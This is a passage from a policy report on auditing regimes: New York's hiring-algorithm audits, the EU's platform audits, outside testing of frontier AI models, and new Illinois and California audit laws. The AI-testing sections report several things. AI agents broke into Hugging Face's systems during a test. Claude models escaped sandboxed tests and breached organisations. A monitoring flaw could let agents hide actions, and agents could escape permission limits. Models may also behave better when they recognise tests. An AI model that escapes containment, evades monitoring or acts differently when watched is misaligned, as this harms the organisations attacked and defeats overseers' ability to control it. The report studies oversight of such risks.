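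The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to improve its handling of complaints, consult the technology office and monitor whether employers renewed their audits each year. It refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process to look for unreported violations. Both refusals weaken its claim about non-compliance, because an agency that waits for complaints and loses most of them has little means of knowing how widespread non-compliance is.

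WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes considerable changes at the department in 2026, including a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450. In September Levine announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. In October the department proposed a rule to stop companies from escaping liability by blaming their technology for a violation. These changes address the shortage of expertise, but the best-known case of Levine's first year, a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash, concerned delivery workers' pay.

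Local Law 144 still lets employers judge whether it covers them. Illinois took a different approach in a law that took effect in January 2026. According to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), an employer there violates civil rights law if its use of AI has a discriminatory effect, so a favorable audit would not rule out a violation.

The clearest of the six failure modes in New York is a scope or standard that misses the hazard. Access also failed, because auditors had trouble getting data. Responsibility was split, because employers could rely on a vendor's audit while the city relied on complaints from applicants who might not know that software had rejected them. The law built in the selection-and-payment conflict, but none of these studies shows that it made a particular auditor lenient. The department's expertise was weak from the start, so delegation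 did not cause that weakness, and no auditor appeared to be irreplaceable.

### Europe's platform audits

The European Union's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. The European Commission, the EU's executive, names the services that qualify and supervises them. Anyone can compare the list of named services with the published reports, which avoids New York's problem with employers that publish nothing. KPMG, which carries out some of these audits, surveyed the second round and found that Temu and one other named service had not yet published a report.

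Under Article 37, each platform must hire and pay an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor may not sell the platform related services in the year before or after the audit, accept a fee that depends on the result, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Gujarat's stricter three-year limit did little good on its own.

In the first round, auditors assessed 19 services against 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the 19 audits. The table shows the results of the first two rounds, as reported in KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

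| Auditors' opinions | Reports published in 2024 | Reports published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Individual obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions look severe because one or a few failed obligations could make the whole opinion negative. But they show that auditors paid by the platforms were willing to record failures. In the second round, for example, 43 per cent of reports gave a negative opinion on the duty to promptly tell people who report content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision.

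The improvement between the two rounds is harder to interpret because four services were new in the second round, and the percentages for individual obligations exclude obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. These made up between 17 and 20 per cent of the total at Facebook, Instagram and the retailer Zalando.

### Standards that nobody defined

The duty to answer a user's complaint is fairly concrete, but Articles 34 and 35 of the act are much less so. They require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to public health, elections or fundamental rights, and neither the act nor the Commission had set a benchmark for doing this well. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked procedures. They asked whether a platform had a documented process and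 had linked each risk it identified to a remedy.

Sometimes the platform supplied the standard it was audited against. Holznagel (2025) reports in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that when EY audited Facebook, it copied the text of the law into its report as the audit criterion and, where the law was vague, added the company's own definition. For example, Facebook had defined a "timely" decision on a user's complaint as one made within 72 hours. Holznagel found no case in which EY called such a definition inadequate. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, specified that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation.

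Publishing these definitions is useful because the Commission and the public can now dispute them. But an auditor who applies them without question is only checking the company against standards it set itself.

In its report on YouTube, EY gave no assurance about the design, operation or monitoring of algorithms, saying that they might not operate as intended. Holznagel argues that this possibility was a reason to investigate further. He found little sign that auditors had tested platforms extensively, for instance by submitting large numbers of complaints and recording what happened.

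In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They found inconsistent methods and little technical depth, which they traced to techniques borrowed from financial auditing. Those techniques suit systems that change slowly, such as a ledger, because a control that works today will probably work tomorrow, but a recommendation algorithm responds to each user. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok explained 34 per cent of the videos shown to certain accounts by saying that the user had commented on similar ones, though those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who only confirmed that TikTok gave explanations would have missed the false ones.

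They propose that auditors create simulated users and record what the platform shows them. For example, to check the ban on targeting children with personalised advertising, an auditor could run accounts that behave like children's and compare the adverts they receive. Like a backcheck, this test measures the result instead of relying on the company's description. However, small choices, such as how long each session lasts, can change the findings.

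The Commission has been more positive in public. One of its officials told MLex, a regulatory news service, that auditors had carried out the first round "diligently" and that it was largely a success.

### Stopping where the regulator starts

The auditors gave no opinion on some of the most important obligations. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had advised that auditors should often withhold a conclusion when the Commission was already investigating the same obligation. The stated reason was that the Commission might hold evidence the auditors hadn't seen. Albert suspects the auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

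Holznagel finds no basis in the act for these gaps. EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully and placed no limits on its work, so poor access can't explain them.

The Commission later criticised conduct that the first-round auditors had declined to judge. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram made it too difficult to report illegal content and to appeal against moderation decisions. EY had withheld conclusions on several of Facebook's duties in these areas. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed the harm from features such as endless scrolling and autoplay. KPMG had withheld its conclusion on TikTok's risk assessment. The companies can still contest these findings.

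The overlap exists because auditors stopped work wherever the Commission had already begun its own, so none of this shows that they looked for these problems and missed them. As a result, Europe lacks paired inspections like those GAO compared at American hospitals.

X, formerly Twitter, came closest to providing such a comparison. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave opinions even on obligations under investigation and was the only first-round auditor to give negative opinions on systemic risk. FTI found that X had not properly examined how its recommendation system affected those risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on this, saying that the Commission might interpret the law differently. It then hired another firm, BDO, which belonged to the industry group and withheld its opinion on the obligations under investigation. According to KPMG, X received no negative opinion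 on any individual obligation in the second round.

X may have had other reasons for changing auditors, and AliExpress changed too. But BDO's report gave no evidence that X had corrected the problems FTI described, and other auditors could see that the strictest of them had been replaced. The switch illustrates the conflict of interest that arises when companies choose and pay their own auditors. A rule letting the Commission choose the auditor, or approve a replacement, would have made the switch much harder.

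In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties. Albert notes that the Commission was still investigating X's handling of systemic risk after two years, so it had neither confirmed nor rejected FTI's findings on that subject.

The Digital Services Act audits also suffered from vague standards and split responsibility. Auditors waited for the Commission, much as the EPA waited for Michigan over Flint's water. Two other failure modes, poor access to data and loss of government expertise, were largely absent. Auditors had a legal right to the platforms' data, although X failed to produce one assessment it claimed to have. The Commission kept enough expertise to investigate for itself, and by KPMG's count in January 2026 it had opened 15 investigations. X replaced its auditor within a year, but the Commission would struggle to do without the three firms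 that carried out most of the audits.

Auditors have more to check in 2026 because of codes of conduct on hate speech and disinformation, guidelines on protecting children and new rules on researchers' access to data. The added detail should make some duties less vague, but platforms still choose and pay their auditors.

### What carries over to frontier AI

New York's problem with employers that publish no audit should be less serious for frontier developers. These developers are few and well known, so a missing audit would be as visible as a missing platform report. A developer could still argue that the rule does not cover a particular model, or a version used only inside the company.

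The European experience with vague standards is more worrying. A duty to manage catastrophic risk adequately is at least as open to interpretation as a duty to reduce systemic risk. Without an agreed benchmark, an auditor could easily do what EY did and check whether the developer had followed its own written policy. That check has some value because companies do break their own policies, but it can't show whether the policy was good enough.

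The methods carry over less well. Anyone with the hiring records can recalculate an impact ratio and should get the same answer. No comparable formula shows whether a general model could help someone attack a power grid. Test results depend on the tools the evaluators give the model and how skilfully they prompt it, so a weak evaluator may miss a dangerous capability. If a second evaluator repeats the test and disagrees with the first, the one who found the capability is usually right.

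An annual audit is reasonable for a platform's complaints procedure, which may stay much the same for a year. But frontier AI developers release new models every few months and use some internally first, so an annual report could describe a model the company has already replaced.

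## The record of outside testing at frontier AI companies

Frontier developers already let outsiders test their models, mostly without being legally required to. OpenAI has done so since it launched GPT-4 in 2023, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, outside teams assessed the model's ability to deceive, carry out cyberattacks and plan laboratory work, among other things.

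Evaluators are outside organisations that test AI models or review a developer's safety practices. Few perform formal audits. Each developer decides which evaluators to admit and what they may see, so the evaluators' record is good evidence about the pressures and limits of voluntary access, but it can't show how they would perform if they had a legal right of access.

### Who does the testing

The best-known evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems. CNBC (2026) reported that METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model deceives people or secretly works against its developer. Transluce, another nonprofit,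 studies how models behave and builds tools for that research.

Commercial firms do similar work. Vals AI, which measures how well models perform tasks in particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. Goodfire analyses what happens inside a model as it runs. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator.

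The UK and US governments also have testing bodies. The UK has the AI Security Institute, and the US has a small centre in the Department of Commerce. The US centre was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Several of these testers can examine the same model. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo, both government bodies and Pattern Labs (a security company now called Irregular) as testers of its key risks. OpenAI also said that outside assessors of its o3 model received early versions as well as the final release candidates.

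| Type of evaluator | Who pays | Access | Time | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits such as METR and Transluce | Mainly donors | Often the same as any user's; at best, internal models, code and some staff | From six days on site to about six weeks in recent reviews at OpenAI | The evaluator writes the report, but the developer can usually have confidential material removed |
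| Commercial firms such as Faculty and Goodfire | Developers, other clients or investors | Set by contract | Set by contract | Set by contract; Goodfire's main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government, about $80 million a year | Models before release, if the developer agrees | Mostly the weeks before a release | The institute publishes some results, and developers summarise others |
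| CAISSI | The US government, $10 million a year | Models before release, if the developer agrees | Mostly the weeks before a release | The centre, which has stopped publishing its research |

### What evaluators could see before 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveys outside testing as of December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, so they could send a model questions and read its answers. A few had more access. For example, in some trials with government institutes, developers shared internal documents and the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering.

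Outside evaluators usually tested a system only once, and developers often changed it afterwards without letting anyone repeat the assessment. Evaluators seldom examined a company's safety culture or the controls around its models. Their contracts were usually confidential, and some developers' safety documents did not name the evaluators they had used. A reader of such a document can't tell whether the company softened or left out a bad result.

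Several employees of evaluators, which would gain from more auditing, helped write the survey, but they are also unusually well placed to describe the contracts. The survey also reports that, before release, the British and American institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed.

A test just before release can also come too late if the company already uses the model internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, and that much depends on the company's own precautions, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model.

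METR tried to address this problem in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Participating developers gave it access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR examined each company as a whole, and it intends to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for a new product. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information could appear in the public version.

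### Two reviews inside OpenAI

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records. METR took no payment for this. It reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

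OpenAI first gave the three researchers two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). To read everything in that time, each of them would have had to get through nearly 3,900 messages and files a day.

The three reviewers gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which their report acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The review revealed an embarrassing amount about the attack, but it may have missed important facts.

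From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood also carried out a less publicised review of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. Each sent one researcher. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could use OpenAI's code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They worked on OpenAI's devices, which could not leave the premises, and someone accompanied them on site.

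Outside evaluators found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape security limits and use all of a user's permissions. Someone who could only send the model questions would probably have missed both. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the patches.

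OpenAI received a 61-page report on the review of its monitoring, while the public received a broad summary in October. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. The review probably improved OpenAI's monitoring, but it gave outsiders little basis for judging how good that monitoring was.

### "Employee-like access"

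In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised to do the same, with "employee-like access".

OpenAI announced its first four agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company presented them partly as a way to meet its commitments under a voluntary White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

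*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of Transluce's assessment. From early December, Transluce staff will spend six weeks examining the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its own models. They can read chains of thought and test a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will take no fee, but OpenAI will pay for the computing.

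OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report, and Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise before release, the restriction on internal models keeps some of the most needed findings from the public. The full report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

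Apollo has more time, with a team of six due to work inside OpenAI for four months and investigate whether models try to undermine the controls placed on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The conditions, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), allow OpenAI to request the removal of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. They also bar Apollo from publishing something it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

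METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within agreed limits, but the assessment will be narrower than it proposed. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and correct problems during training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

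In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would give an employee who wants to report a problem confidentially good reason not to approach Apollo.

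OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Developers legitimately worry that an evaluator who works with several of them could carry one company's secrets to another.

The new terms improve on the summer's monitoring review in one respect, by letting readers know where to be cautious. Apollo can explain how removed material affects its conclusions and say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI declined.

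Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI published for assessors in September include time for the company to fix problems before findings are published. This extra time may also affect what readers see. A delay makes sense when a finding describes a security flaw that others could exploit, but it is harder to justify when the finding is that the company ignored a warning.

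### Depending on the next invitation

Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer for privileged access. Without it, the evaluator can test only what any customer can, so losing access can be as damaging as losing a fee.

Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that evaluators were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that the developers would keep working with them, according to CalMatters. This is strong evidence that the pressure exists, since saying so goes against his own employer's interests. But CalMatters did not quote him as saying that METR had ever softened a finding.

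In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat in the California State Assembly, similarly says that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She wondered what they weren't telling her. Her account is weaker evidence than Saurous's testimony because it is second-hand and names nobody, though evaluators who fear losing access would probably not want to be named.

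METR's experience is more encouraging. It published damaging findings about the Hugging Face attack in August and reported flaws in OpenAI's monitoring in October, and OpenAI still chose it as an assessor in November. But this is only one case, and politicians and the press were watching OpenAI closely at the time, so dropping METR would have looked terrible. A less famous evaluator might not have the same protection when the company is under less scrutiny.

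Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture raises the more familiar problem of a developer paying its own evaluator. Anthropic says it will pay Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess.

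Donors can have preferences too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people fear a catastrophe from AI. If such ties bias an evaluator, they are more likely to make it too alarmed than too lenient. Others could check for either bias if evaluators published their methods and evidence, but evaluators' agreements with developers often prevent this.

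A legal mandate could let evaluators test without needing an invitation. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent testing that is just for show. The voluntary reviews can't settle this disagreement because the companies in them chose to take part, and a company that wanted to hide something could have stayed out or offered less access.

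### Three dismissals

Evaluators also depend on employees who can tell them where to look. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the Hugging Face review, and Balesni had also worked on the company's investigation of the attack.

Balesni and Korbak both linked their dismissals to their contact with evaluators. Korbak said OpenAI told him in person that it had dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. Balesni said OpenAI no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she still had access from earlier work because she could not get the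 IT staff to remove it.

OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. The company said the three had violated its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR declined to comment.

In a post reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for talking to METR, which he said had been his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, though this is his own inference.

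The public evidence can't establish who is right. A company may have good legal reasons not to describe an employee's misconduct, but it may also use confidentiality to hide a pretext. Employees could also have broken a rule without realising it if nobody had told them clearly what they could share. In a letter that Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

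Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but the November agreement shows that it did not, at least in the short term. He also said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Even if OpenAI dismissed all three for good reasons, other employees may now tell evaluators less.

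### When the test is at fault

Tests can cause harm. Anthropic has disclosed that its Claude models reached the open internet from cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed off, then got into real organisations' systems. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April. METR is investigating these incidents too. The incidents show that people who test dangerous abilities need to be good at containing a model as well as measuring it.

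Measurement has become harder as models improve. METR is best known for measuring models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026, METR said its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. In June, it said its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust.

Long tasks are expensive to write and to time with human experts, so test sets tend to include few of them. If a test set has ten tasks longer than 16 hours, one extra success raises a model's score on those tasks by ten percentage points. METR was right to publish the warning, but a regulator who had written a time-horizon limit into a rule would have had no reliable measurement of some of the strongest models.

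Evaluators can also measure the wrong thing. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the testing of AI agents, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests would check only whether the agent had made the right booking, so it could pass despite making a serious mistake along the way. Finding such a mistake requires checking every step, which takes much more work, as METR and Redwood discovered with the Hugging Face records.

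Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in ordinary use. A model that misbehaves in 5 per cent of real tasks and never recognises a test would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of passing 100 tests without misbehaving, so a clean record would be good evidence of a lower rate. If the model had an 80 per cent chance of recognising each test, and behaved perfectly whenever it did, its chance of a clean record would rise to about 37 per cent, and that record would be much weaker evidence. If it recognised every test, a clean record would be no evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. A failure is still informative, because recognising tests would normally make a model look better than it is.

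### The government's own testers

Government institutes don't need a developer's money, and a developer can't easily threaten their survival. But the institutes still depend on developers to share models voluntarily, and they need enough staff to test those models.

The American centre's budget is very small for the job. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. METR's recent funding commitments are about seven times the centre's annual budget, although donors may intend that money to last several years. A larger budget pays for specialists whom AI companies also want to hire, but it doesn't guarantee better tests.

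The centre has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days. A replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of its parent institute has also served as the centre's acting director.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. It is too early to judge either prediction, but outsiders would have difficulty testing the first because the centre has stopped publishing its research.

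In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre no longer released its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. By then OpenAI, one of the companies whose models it tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. In November, the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

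## What AI audit laws and bills require

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Most other measures that governments and companies announced around that time leave audits optional.

In September, California passed two laws that regulate AI auditors but do not require anyone to hire one. Connecticut has only a pilot scheme for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to verify the safety of AI systems or developers. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is still a bill, and its final terms are uncertain because it is reportedly being rewritten. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies only to developers that sign it, and the White House accord of 29 September is a pledge.

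### The Illinois mandate

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later. California and New York already had laws on safety disclosures by large developers, but Illinois added an audit requirement.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a yearly audit of any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company that first meets both conditions after the start of 2028 has 90 days before the requirement applies.

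From 2028, each of these companies must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company tests for dangerous abilities, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of models it uses only internally. The act does not set a maximum level of risk or specify which tests a model must pass.

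The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the section of the act that contains these duties. That section also requires the company to publish reports on new models, regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, and make truthful statements about risk. The duties to report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit has to cover them only where the company's framework does.

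### From hiring an auditor to an adverse finding

Suppose a developer called Larch has revenue of $2 billion. Larch promises in its framework that a team will test whether a new model can evade monitoring, and that the head of safety will approve the results, before engineers use the model widely inside the company.

In January 2028, Larch asks three firms for bids and hires one for $600,000. Larch doesn't need the state to approve its choice, and the state keeps no list of approved auditors. The act requires the auditor to be competent and to have experience working with specialists in frontier safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result.

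The lead auditor has a right to all materials she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what Larch has published. For security, Larch makes her read them at its offices and forbids her to copy them or take notes away. The act allows these restrictions.

The auditor finds in Larch's logs that engineers began using a new model in April, three weeks before the test was complete. The head of safety approved it afterwards. The act requires the auditor to describe only "material" deviations, so she must decide whether this was one. She decides it was, records Larch's explanation that a deadline was close, and recommends a technical lock on untested models. She could still conclude that Larch had "substantially complied" overall.

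Larch receives the report on 1 October. By 31 October it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Larch removes the model's name and the dates as trade secrets, and explains the redactions in general terms. If officials ask to see more, the act entitles them only to a report "with redactions". The act doesn't require Larch to supply an unredacted report, though the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some, because it exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests.

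The adverse finding doesn't by itself require Larch to install the lock, repeat the test or stop using the model. The attorney general can sue, because breaking its own framework violates the act, but the penalty is at most $1 million (0.05 per cent of Larch's revenue) for a first violation and $3 million for later violations. The attorney general must also decide whether to sue without knowing how long the engineers used the untested model, though a lawsuit could force Larch to disclose the dates.

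Nobody else can sue under the act, although it doesn't affect rights under other laws. A person whom the model later harmed could still read at least part of the auditor's report before going to court, which would leave her better off than the teacher who lived near the paint factory.

The finding also depended on what Larch had promised. If its framework had allowed the test within a month of first use, the same conduct would have complied. Larch could change the framework to allow this if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could also hire a different auditor for 2029.

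### California regulates the auditors

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains the idea behind the law, which is that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify the companies' claims. The two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 deal with the people who might do some of that verification.

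SB 813 lets an auditor apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for designation as an IVO. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly says that no developer has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit. The agency must publish criteria for designation and procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for example over a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity. IVOs may accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess if it doesn't depend on the result.

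Earlier versions of the bill went further. One would have had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. By June 2026, the bill no longer included that protection and provided for a state commission to write safety standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The final law did not include the commission either.

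A weaker liability rule survived. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq suggests courts may treat such an audit as a mitigating factor, though it says the exact meaning is unclear. The rule could also help a victim, because an audit that identified a danger would be good evidence against a developer that ignored it.

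The second law, AB 1405, requires anyone who sells or conducts a covered audit in California to register with the same agency from January 2029. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems an AI system needs to comply with state law. An evaluator that only measures what a model can do would probably not have to register.

Registered auditors can't audit their own work or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the client company in the previous 12 months. Licensed accountants can satisfy these rules by following their profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

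On 18 September, after several AI agents had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations' systems, Newsom brought the deadlines forward. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* requires the agency to publish the IVO criteria by May 2027 and open the register of auditors by December 2027. Newsom did not make audits compulsory, but he asked officials to report by 16 November on four possible changes to the law. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that some of these ideas were in a bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

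The four changes were to place independent verification organizations (IVOs) inside developers' offices, have them verify developers' safety documents, require a shutdown mechanism for frontier models, and make developers report more incidents in which they lose control of a model.

### A code and a pledge

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers may sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, or they may show compliance in another way. Signatories agree to have both their own staff and qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that could pose systemic risks.

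The code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the full assessment, or if the developer searches early and fails to find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable in a field with few evaluators, but it also rewards a developer for searching badly. Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators, or explain why they used none.

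The White House accord has even less legal force, because a company that ignored it might embarrass itself but would not break a law. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that month that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

The table compares the terms for audits or outside evaluations in Illinois's binding law, California's two laws and Europe's code.

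| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must anyone have one? | Yes, large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | No | Signatories with models that pose systemic risks, with two exceptions |
| Who selects the auditor? | The developer | The audited company | The developer |
| Who pays? | The developer | The audited company | The code does not fix this |
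| What standard applies? | The act's requirements and the developer's own framework | Recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist | The code's rules for testing and the developer's own risk limits |
| What access is guaranteed? | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | None, but the report must describe gaps in access | "Adequate" access, information and time |
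| Who backchecks the auditor? | Nobody | Nobody routinely; the agency may investigate complaints | Nobody routinely; the Commission can evaluate a model itself |
| Who sees the report? | The developer; the state and the public see a redacted copy | The audited company | The developer; the AI Office receives available reports |
| What follows a bad finding? | Nothing automatic; the attorney general may sue over the breach | Nothing automatic | The developer must take it into account; the Commission can investigate and impose fines |
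| Does passing reduce liability? | The act gives no protection | The audit counts as evidence but doesn't decide the case | No protection from damages claims; commitments under the code can affect a fine |

### The six failure modes under these laws

*Selection-and-payment conflict.* Illinois and California both prohibit fees that depend on the audit's result (California does so for IVOs), but a developer can still rehire a lenient auditor. AB 1405 states that reasonable payment for an audit is not by itself a conflict of interest, and neither state requires developers to change auditors after a set number of years. Illinois doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell the developer consulting. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version lets them seek such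 a job as soon as the audit ends.

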